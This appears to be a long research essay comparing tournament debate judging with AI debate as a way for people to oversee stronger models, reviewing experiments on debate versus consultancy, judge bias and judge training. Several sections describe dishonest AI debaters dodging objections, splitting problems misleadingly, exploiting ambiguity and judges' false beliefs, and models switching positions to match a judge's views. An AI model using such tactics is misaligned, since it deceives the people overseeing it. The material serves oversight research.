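*The "dirty slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech University thesis on parliamentary debate, looked for political bias in existing tournament data and surveyed perceptions of it. Both pointed to political bias. The tournament data matter more, because the survey shows only what people think about judging, and losing debaters have a motive to blame the judge. But biased judging and weak cases are hard to tell apart even in tournament results, since a political side that loses more often may have had the harder motions.

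Eusebius McKaiser, a political analyst who placed in the top twenty speakers at the 2005 world championship, argued in the Monash Debating Review that conservative positions on moral and social questions face a higher burden of proof than liberal ones. This is an opinion based on personal experience, not tournament results. McKaiser thought that either side has a roughly equal chance of winning economic motions, because people take tax less personally than sex and identity.

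McKaiser argues that an argument has to be psychologically persuasive as well as logically sound, and that most people at international tournaments share the liberal view that the state should leave individuals alone unless they harm others. A judge with that view may fill gaps in a liberal argument without noticing them.

McKaiser illustrated the point with an example from a training workshop in Qatar, where a student said her school had debated whether to legalise prostitution "in the West". McKaiser asked why the motion did not concern the Middle East, and she replied that the team in favour would then have no arguments and would lose. An argument from bodily autonomy has the same logical form in Doha as in London, but she expected the audience to accept it only in London.

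The pattern McKaiser describes may have another explanation. If few debaters hold conservative views or practise defending them, they may defend them badly, and a fair judge would then vote against them. McKaiser, a committed liberal, admitted to dreading the conservative side of such motions, which probably made him argue it less well.

McKaiser suggests that judges ask themselves whether the speaker established a liberal conclusion or the judge filled in the argument, and that they offer stronger conservative arguments in feedback after the decision. McKaiser reported no test of either remedy. The random-judge method that Nguyễn and Kryger used for gender could show whether conservative cases do better before conservative judges. But it would miss much of the bias McKaiser describes, because McKaiser thinks even conservative judges expect more proof from the conservative side.

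### When the false answer sounds right

In AI debate, a judge who already favours one answer needs stronger evidence to vote for the other. Suppose a judge thinks the true answer has a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, and the debate provides evidence that should triple those odds to 3 to 4. The judge now gives the true answer a 43% chance and still votes for the false one. A judge who began at 80% would end at 92% after the same debate.

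Both of these hypothetical judges weighed the evidence fairly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, makes the problem worse. If the first judge gave the evidence for the true answer only half its proper weight, measured in log-odds, the judge's final confidence in that answer would be 30% instead of 43%.

The dishonest debater gets this head start without doing anything, and the honest debater can't copy it the way it could copy a longer speech. The advantage also appears where the judge most needs help. For instance, many people would accept that nobody could photograph a black hole because no light escapes from it. This is false but sounds like physics, so an honest debater has to overcome the belief before the judge will take the details of an actual photograph seriously.

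### Contested claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Someone who believes masks work may still misjudge a specific claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

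Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. The judge then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, could ask questions, and decided again. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant and had sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' general views | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
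| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics' was 4.7 points higher. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Debate's advantage among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference in its advantage between the two groups (p = 0.13).

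The groups also started with similar accuracy. General scepticism about COVID-19 hardly affected how well people judged these claims. The experiment is therefore a better test of debate among people who disagree than among people who are mostly wrong.

Judges' confidence in their first answers gives a better idea of how hard it is to correct a firm mistake. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence (up to 40 out of 100) and 33.3% of those held with high confidence (70 or more). Consultancy corrected 53.6% and 41.9%, respectively. The difference between the formats was not significant at either confidence level.

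Debate did make judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence ratings after consultancies were worse than always saying 50%.

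### Unfamiliar technical topics

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which a false general belief would make a specific false statement more attractive. They asked each person about the general topic first, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then about the specific statements in the debate. They kept the groups with true and false general beliefs roughly equal in size, randomly dropping responses from the larger group where necessary. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

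| General belief | Format | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| True | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. People with a false general belief improved the most with debate, but they were still wrong more often than right. None of the changes within a single belief group was significant after correction for multiple tests.

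The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than the comparison before and after debate. The consultancy judges started ten points higher, partly because fewer of them had a false general belief. The final gap of about nine points between the 92 debate judges and the 80 consultancy judges could also easily be due to chance.

A false general belief did not seem to make people harder to correct. Among those who started with the wrong specific answer, debate corrected 13 of the 36 who had a false general belief and 6 of the 18 who had a true one, about a third of each group. The false belief mattered mainly because more of the people who held it started with the wrong answer.

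Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Those with a false general belief were right 47.9% of the time, compared with 31.3% on the original statement before the debate. They may have revised the general belief as well as the specific answer. But the two statements could differ in difficulty, and the whole group's accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

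The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them and some are open to argument, which limits what we can learn from the experiment. For example, one "true" general statement was that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A judge who disagreed might have had a stricter idea of what counts as an organ.

The researchers also required the dishonest debater to defend the false general belief. In a debate on American aviation policy, it had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so the honest debater could rebut it by naming Concorde. A dishonest debater free to choose its arguments would probably admit that Concorde flew and mislead the judge about something harder to check. Correcting false beliefs may be more difficult against that kind of opponent.

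### What an opponent adds

The averages combine judges' changes from the wrong answer to the right one with changes in the opposite direction. The table separates them, using counts calculated from the papers' percentages.

| Experiment | Format | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
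| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started with the wrong answer. Its advantage in both experiments came from judges who started with the right one, because the presence of an opponent made it harder for a debater to talk them out of it.

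The consultancy figures average two very different situations, so the result may be less disappointing for debate as a cure for false beliefs than it sounds. When the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment argued for the true answer to a judge who held a false one, 62 of 83 judgments were right. When the consultant argued for the judge's false answer, only 17 of 90 were. Accuracy with debate fell between the two. Someone with a mistaken belief would do best with a single honest expert and worst with a single dishonest one, and debate is useful because the judge can't tell which kind of expert is talking.

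In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, and in 71 of those 133 they switched from a correct answer to a false one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that consultants who disagree with a judge often provoke resistance, but these results are more consistent with compliance.

Each consultant defended a randomly assigned answer. An AI adviser that told people what they already believed would produce the worst case, 17 out of 90, far more often.

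### Debaters that know the judge's views

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of moral dilemmas, models often switched to the judge's side when the judge's described views conflicted with their own. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. To establish the models' views, they asked every question five times and then reworded it, keeping only the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models stayed consistent.

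The models rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Expecting an opponent did not reliably make them switch less often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, but the two OpenAI models switched more often as debaters.

The study shows that models use information about the judge's opinions without being trained to. Its questions had no correct answers, so it does not show that models will abandon a known truth to please a judge. A debater with an assigned side can't switch, but it can still choose arguments that appeal to the judge's beliefs, and the dishonest side has more to gain from this when those beliefs are false.

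It is unclear whether flattery would have won these debates, because the actual judge did not play the character in the description. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, but this may not mean that switching sides had less to offer. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, and if it shared the debaters' views on many questions, a model defending its own view was also defending the judge's. Carro and colleagues took the consistent verdicts as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered, although one side of a dilemma may also have better arguments.

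Rahman and colleagues tested more directly whether debaters benefit from knowing the judge's beliefs. They gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 views of the study's human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had this information and 77.3% when the debaters did not. This small difference does not suggest that the information helped the dishonest side. But both debaters had the same information, and neither had been trained to exploit it.

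### Trust in the AI's answer

A judge's prior belief can also come from the AI being judged. If people know that a system is usually right, its answer becomes the one they find plausible, even when it is wrong.

In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before deciding. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions written by the model.

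Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. The model was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all its answers without any research would have done about as well.

Participants who did research became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took finding nothing that contradicted the answer as support for it. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Subject specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

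Recchia and colleagues interpret the rising confidence as confirmation bias, but some of it may have been reasonable deference. The model was right three times out of four, and a non-expert who finds nothing against its answer after 20 minutes of research has a little more reason to believe it. For difficult questions, the first few pages of web search results can also contain misleading evidence. Whatever the cause, participants could not reliably catch the model's mistakes through their own research.

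The experiment did not test debate over several turns, so it can't show whether an opponent would have helped. A preliminary study that came closer gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw one argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped slightly, but neither side could respond to the other and expose its errors.

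AI debate could have the same problem if the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the main system would normally give. An experimenter could show that answer to half of the judges before the debate and hide it from the rest. The difference in accuracy between the two groups on questions the system gets wrong would measure how much misplaced trust remains after a debate.

### Language models with assigned beliefs

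The LLM judges already knew many of the facts in the technical debates, so Carro and colleagues instructed models to adopt a false general belief so that they would begin with wrong answers. The table compares these judges with the same models given no assigned belief. Each cell shows accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
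| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

When these four models had no assigned belief, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2's accuracy, but it made GPT-5.2 less accurate when the model had a false belief to maintain. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no benefit without an assigned belief and the largest correction with one. A good result from one model is therefore weak evidence of how another will handle a mistaken belief.

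When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged, debate widened the accuracy gap between those that started with a true belief and those that started with a false one. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% in the first group and fell in the second. The transcripts contained arguments for both answers, which may have given each judge support for its initial belief. Consultancy narrowed the gap, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second, possibly because the judges deferred to whichever consultant they heard.

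These figures may partly reflect the model's role-playing. The model had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief may be following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate. People with real misconceptions have no such instruction, so a model with assigned beliefs is a poor substitute for them.

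Smaller models did badly even without an assigned belief. Accuracy fell after debate for all three that the researchers tested, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance. Prompting the models or directly changing their internal activations could make false beliefs more or less common at the start, but debate did not significantly improve accuracy under any of these methods.

### A procedure for handling prior beliefs

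The experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to know whether a debate works on judges who begin wrong:

1. Before the debate, ask the judges which answer they believe and how confident they are. Ask about the broader topic too.
2. Choose judges so that about half hold the false belief.
3. Keep the judges' beliefs from the debaters.
4. Report accuracy separately for judges who began wrong, and count how many who began right changed to the false answer.

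Rahman's and Carro's teams both recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, but neither included a group that judged without first stating a belief. People who commit to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so asking for one beforehand could make debate look less effective. The alternative is to have different people answer without seeing a debate. This removes the commitment, but researchers then can't tell which judges changed their minds.

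Nobody has directly compared balanced and unbalanced groups of judges, but the mix can change the overall result considerably. In the debates on technical topics, judges with a true general belief ended at 70.2% accuracy and those with a false one at 44.4%. At those rates, overall accuracy would have been about 50% if 80% of the judges had held the false belief, and 65% if only 20% had. An experimenter could therefore make debate look effective or useless by changing the mix of judges. Reporting accuracy separately for each group avoids this problem, even if the groups are unequal in size.

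Neither balancing the judges nor reporting their results separately makes any judge more accurate. Hiding the judges' beliefs from the debaters is the only step that could change a verdict, and its only direct test is the comparison between 78.5% and 77.3% with LLM judges. Hiding beliefs could also make it harder for an honest debater to correct a judge's mistake. A debater who knows that the judge thinks black holes are impossible to photograph can begin by explaining that the pictures show glowing gas around the hole. Without that information, the debater may use its 100 words on something the judge never doubted.

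## Choosing and training judges

Hiding a judge's beliefs from the debaters does not correct those beliefs. Tournaments try to improve the judges themselves by training new ones, watching how they decide and putting the best judges in charge of panels. Designers of AI debates could copy much of this system. But tournament debates have no known correct answers, so tournaments can check only whether new judges agree with experienced ones, not whether either group is right.

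### From trainee to chair

Volunteers at a small tournament may get only a briefing. The Law Society of Scotland's *Information for judges* describes a schools tournament where new judges read a handbook and watch a compulsory webinar. In February 2026, the organisers also held an online session on debate structure, the judge's role, scoring and feedback.

International championships offer more training. WUDC's *Training Resources* lists a 2021 five-module course for new judges and a 2022 programme with strategy workshops, model debates and discussions of past motions. WSDC (2021) ran a judges' academy for the world schools championship. Its trainers used questions from earlier judge tests and had new judges score a recorded speech from a 2018 round between New Zealand and Korea. Because everyone scores the same speech, a trainer can show a new judge when their score is far from everyone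 else's.

New judges then practise on live rounds. At the world university championship, trainees join the panel's discussion but have no vote. Under the 2015 manual, most become voting judges after a round or two, especially if their colleagues give them good feedback.

New Zealand's university circuit has a more demanding process. A trainee watches a real round, decides it alone, fills in a ballot and defends the decision to the accredited judge in the room. The judges later discuss whether they agreed with the result, whether any disagreement was reasonable and how close the trainee's scores were to their own. Two senior judges from different campuses must approve the trainee. They look for consistency over several rounds, so one poor decision doesn't necessarily rule a trainee out.

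At the World Universities Debating Championships, the chief judges also use feedback to decide which judges to promote to chair in later rounds. Under the championships' manual, teams rate the judge who explained the decision, chairs rate the other judges on their panel, and those judges rate the chair.

Ratings from teams are a doubtful measure of good judgment. According to the manual, debaters cannot reliably judge their own rounds, because they want to win and miss parts of the debate while preparing their speeches. Teams can rate a judge's explanation, so a judge who explains poor decisions very well might rise quickly. The manual lists a related pitfall, in which judges decide fast and then look for reasons to support the decision.

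### Agreement and accuracy

Each of these methods compares judges with other people's opinions. According to the manual, there is no deeper truth about what an 82-point speech is, so judges should follow the standards of the whole pool. WSDC's trainers told judges never to admit to a team that they had made the wrong call, because "you did not". That is defensible in a contest of persuasion, but in an AI debate even a sincere and careful judge can be wrong.

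Even without an answer key, the rate at which two judges disagree limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 42 of 100 debates, at least 42 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 79%.

Frequent agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are accurate. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree in 58% of debates. Suppose training teaches both to count every unanswered argument as a point won, and dishonest debaters respond by making lots of small claims. The judges might now agree in 95% of debates but be right in only 65%. Tournament organizers would see much more consistent judging, even though the same change would make AI debate less reliable.

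Tournament training also teaches judges to ignore their specialist knowledge. A designer who hires experienced tournament judges for an AI debate will have to tell them that they may now use it.

### The case against lay judges

Sam Block, then editor of the Monash Association of Debaters' *Monash Debating Review*, argued in the journal in 2012 that tournaments should not use lay judges. To follow a strong debate, judges must take notes very quickly and remember which team made each argument first. Experienced judges develop their own shorthand for this. The rules are also hard to apply without practice, and Block noted that even judges who attend briefings do not always follow the guidelines. Block thought that correcting lay judges during the panel's discussion comes too late, because someone who misunderstands the rules will have watched the whole debate differently.

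Block found it hardest to judge as the imaginary "ordinary reasonable voter". Real voters have opinions on the motion, and a panel of them will often share the same ones. After seven years of judging, Block reported reading less into debates, thanks to deliberate effort and criticism from teams and colleagues.

Block did not object to beginners who were learning to judge, and accepted that a poor tournament might have to let a sponsor judge its final. Block argues from experience and does not compare lay and expert verdicts. Block's improvement as a judge is also hard to verify, because the colleagues who pointed out Block's mistakes had learned to judge in the same community.

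The opposing view is that expert judges come to reward things that only insiders value. Andy Hume's account of faster, denser speeches and David Africa's complaint about buzzwords both suggest that debaters adapt to such tastes. The world championship manual raised a related concern in 2015. It argued that because so much "insider knowledge" was unwritten, judges fell back on intuition and local norms, and talented debaters without expert coaches were at a disadvantage. It also told judges not to reward teams for debating the way the judge would have coached them, which suggests that some judges did.

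One of Block's examples of a rule that outsiders find strange also supports this side. In British Parliamentary debate, teams debate the motion as the opening government team defines it, rather than the motion itself. This keeps eight speakers on one subject, but in an AI debate it could let a dishonest debater replace a hard question with a more convenient one.

Neither side has shown whose verdicts are better, but Block's case is weaker for AI debate than for tournaments. A written transcript removes the need for fast notes, and two debaters are easier to keep track of than four teams. Judges still need to follow difficult arguments and notice when a debater has dodged a question. Debate experience may help with that, but so may experience as an editor, a scientist or a lawyer.

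### When good judges still failed

In 2019, an OpenAI team found that choosing better judges might not be enough. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they first planned to show debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The debaters were people who exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them.

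The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It used this target instead of running statistical comparisons with other methods. The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

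Dishonest debaters avoided discussing the weak points in their arguments, and judges lost track of which objections they had answered. For example, when an honest debater asked one of them to consider ice of uneven density, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters also often divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so even an able judge who checked every claim would have found nothing wrong.

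Barnes and colleagues therefore changed the format to make the judge's task smaller:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, written at the same time.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or contests the objections to its own argument.
4. The debate moves to one contested objection, and the debaters repeat the process.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches a set depth, the judge decides who is right about the last claim. That decision settles the whole debate.

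In the simplest example, the dishonest debater says there are nine prime numbers up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. They narrow the dispute to the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts five and the honest debater four, and then to the primes between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater says there are two and the honest debater says there is only one, 7. The judge now has to check only the numbers between 5 and 10 instead of counting all the primes up to 20.

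But "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the dishonest debater is right that there are two primes, 5 and 7, but has counted 5 twice, having already included it among the lower numbers. If it excludes 5, the count of two is false. A debater who can switch between the two meanings can answer either objection.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. In the example, it says that the range excludes 5, and the honest debater attacks the count. If it had said that the range includes 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. The honest debater can also question several copies and show the judge any contradiction between their answers.

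This differs from cross-examination in policy debate, where opponents remember everything said so far and can adjust their answers. Software can restore an AI debater to an earlier state. For human debaters, the team suggested a substitute, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Barnes and colleagues also proved that cross-examination helps in a simplified mathematical model, where a basic program replaces the judge. Without it, debate can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Cross-examination extends this to problems in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

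The practical evidence is less formal. The team tested the rules mostly on its own members and contractors, and reported that cross-examination seemed to help but gave no accuracy figure. The rules also left a serious problem unsolved, because a dishonest debater can offer a huge argument with a small flaw somewhere inside it. If the honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw, they have nothing to narrow the debate to, and the rules treat the argument as correct. More judge training would not help, because the judge never sees the flaw.

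### University debaters as judges

The judges were much closer to Block's ideal in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, which found 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. At least 15 of the 19 participants had a year or more of competitive debating experience, and participants both debated and judged. The judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop.

Michael and colleagues also gave the judges the correct answer immediately after each debate, which no tournament can do. They wanted the judges to learn from their mistakes and change their approach.

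The judges' accuracy varied widely. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Two judges of average accuracy, picked in advance, would get all 36 right about twice in 1,000 attempts. These two were picked afterwards because they came top, so luck is more plausible than that figure suggests, but some of the difference is probably skill. The experiment cannot show whether that skill came from debating, because it had no comparison group of judges without debating experience.

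Even these judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In the scoring system described earlier, a judge who says "50%" and stops at once gets −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. The penalty for continuing explains at most 0.2 of the consultancy score, so even without it, the consultancy judges would have done at least as well by saying "50%" at once. They were right three times out of four, but their confident mistakes lowered their average score more than their correct verdicts raised it.

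The judges' mistakes suggest what training should cover. Going by the researchers' percentages, 24 of the 154 human debates ended in a wrong verdict. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in seven, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. In the other eight, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the other debater couldn't answer the argument that decided the verdict.

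Requiring judges to hear one more round after the first, and after any change of mind, could prevent that last kind of mistake. In the best case, if the rule had corrected all eight mistakes and caused no new ones, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, but some of those debates had other problems too. Software can enforce the rule, which makes it more dependable than asking judges to be patient.

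Experienced judges also developed conventions during the experiment, much as critics of expert judging would predict. Michael and colleagues asked them only to find the answer the question writer had marked as correct, but the judges came to vote heavily against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This convention usually makes sense, and Barnes and colleagues had written it into their instructions. But it failed when an honest debater misread the story, or when a dishonest one persuaded the judge that its opponent had lied. A debater trained to win might learn to get its opponent accused of lying.

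### Experience as protection against bias

The detective study by Liu and colleagues lets us compare more and less experienced judges of the same debates. Before reading, participants rated their experience of judging and debating, and their familiarity with detective stories. The researchers also measured participants' familiarity with the bias that the altered speeches exploited. None of these measures predicted better accuracy.

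People who knew detective stories well named the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for people who knew them least. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the researchers tested several measures, so it may well be due to chance. Even weaker evidence suggested that people with moderate judging experience followed the altered speeches more than beginners or veterans did.

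Knowing about a bias did not seem to protect people from it, though a useful amount of protection is still possible. The odds of choosing the altered side stayed the same with each additional point of familiarity on a seven-point scale (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). But even a small effect per point adds up across the scale. If the odds change evenly with each point, the interval is consistent with someone at the top having anywhere from 0.43 to 2.2 times the odds of someone at the bottom.

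These participants were also paid recruits from an online platform who rated their own experience. Some may have counted judging a few school debates as experience, or claimed to know the bias because they had heard of jargon. The finding is a good reason not to select judges by asking about their background, but it does not show how practice with immediate correction would affect them.

Expertise may not explain why Michael's university judges reached 84% accuracy while readers of the plain detective debates reached 51%. The judges could ask questions, see verified quotations and ask for more rounds, whereas the readers had a fixed transcript and a different kind of puzzle.

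### Language models that check the argument

Developers can give an LLM judge far more practice than any person has time for, and early LLM judges needed it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described one that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge believed every consultant, and half of them were arguing for the wrong answer, it would be right only half the time. A later project led by Samuel Arnesen trained a better-calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. That judge's accuracy still rose as the debaters got stronger.

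A well-calibrated judge may still not use a critic's help. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions for debate to beat consultancy when a weaker model judges a stronger one. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a judge who has seen only the answer. The judge must then check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking, and debate's advantage over consultancy on the score described earlier.

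| Debater and judge | Task | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate | Debate's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

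In the last two pairings, the judges checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had already done the checking. Those critics were also hardly better than the judges at classifying answers. Because both conditions went unmet in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which one matters more, and it covered only five pairings. It does show that it is not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of the debater in every pairing.

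Elasky and colleagues describe one success and one failure. In the first, a program had to construct a tree, a branching network, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a requested total. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points in the tree, but the true minimum is higher. With three points, the minimum is 5, but the program allowed a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program, but it rejected the program after checking a critic's counterexample.

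In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. Anyone who trains a judge to show its checks should verify some of them, because a judge can invent checks just as a debater can invent quotations.

The three judges that benefited from debate improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. Opus 4.5 fits this pattern less well. It initially rejected too many correct answers, and its largest change was to accept more of them.

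Accepting a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake in training, because it rewards the model for flawed work, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. Telling the judge to be sceptical may do little to prevent this mistake. Elasky and colleagues originally gave Qwen3.5-35B such instructions, and found that it rejected many more correct answers without accepting many fewer wrong ones, mostly in consultancy. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so part of the original advantage had come from instructions that made consultancy perform worse.

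### Testing a judge before use

These results support a test on debates with known answers, whether the judge is a person or a model:

1. Collect questions that resemble the real ones, and set some aside for the final test.
2. Let judges practise on the rest, with the correct answer after each verdict.
3. Run the final test and record wrong answers accepted, correct answers rejected and the judge's confidence.
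4. For an LLM judge, also compare its accuracy without a critic to the critic's accuracy, and read some transcripts to see whether its checks are real.
5. Repeat the test with harder questions and stronger debaters.

To test whether the practice works, a designer can randomly assign new judges to practise or not, then give both groups the same final test. If practice raises agreement but not accuracy, it has taught the judges a convention. Similarly, if an LLM's decisions closely matched those of experienced tournament judges, that would show the model had learned their standards, including any bad ones.

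Accuracy alone can hide an important difference between judges. In this invented example, both judges get 80% on a test in which half of the answers are wrong:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 36% | 4% | 80% | 70% |
| Judge B | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Judge A looks as good as Judge B on easier questions but worse on harder ones, where the debaters' answers are more often wrong. People most want to use AI debate for these harder questions.

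Short tests are also unreliable. Suppose a judge must get at least 18 of 20 debates right to qualify. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% will pass about 9% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 90% will fail about a third of the time. With 100 debates and a pass mark of 85, the weaker judge passes about 1% of the time and the better one about 96%. But at ten minutes per debate, that test takes a person almost 17 hours. That is reasonable for an LLM, but for people it may be better to keep measuring accuracy during paid work by mixing in questions with known answers.

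Hard questions with trustworthy answers are difficult to find. Michael and colleagues used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone in another group got right with unlimited time. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could reliably answer. For one question, about the odd behaviour of slinky springs, videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. A judge who got that question wrong might have heard no good argument for the right answer, so the mistake would be weak evidence of poor judging.

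## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Even a well-trained judge gets some debates wrong, so tournaments often give important rounds to several judges. Tournaments combine the judges' verdicts in two main ways. In the knockout rounds of American policy debate, a panel usually has three or more judges. Each fills in a ballot without consulting the others, and the team with more ballots wins, so a three-judge panel may decide 3–0 or 2–1. In British Parliamentary debate, the judges try to reach agreement through discussion and vote only if they cannot.

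British Parliamentary panels have a practical reason to confer, because four teams can finish in 24 different orders and three judges may arrive at three different rankings. Counting votes on each pair of teams does not always settle the order. Suppose one judge ranks three of the teams A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking has majority support. An AI debate usually has only two possible answers, so an odd number of judges produces a majority without conferring, and conferring is worthwhile only if it makes the verdict more accurate.

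Discussion can correct a mistake, for instance when one judge noticed a reply that another missed. It also lets a confident judge sway the rest, and it can erase the evidence that they disagreed. Bob Nimmo, who worked in the results office at several world and European championships, explained in the Monash Debating Review that staff enter every ballot into two separate databases and compare them with software. A further check of more than 2,000 ballots found no errors in team points and only two in speaker points. Data entry is therefore very reliable, but each room submits only one ballot, so the records don't show what the judges thought before they talked.

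### Measuring agreement

Panels whose judges vote separately give better evidence of how often judges agree. When three judges split 2–1, one of the three pairs of judges agrees, and when they vote 3–0, all three pairs do. If three in every eight panels split, two judges picked at random from the same panel will agree 75% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who tossed coins would agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

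kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

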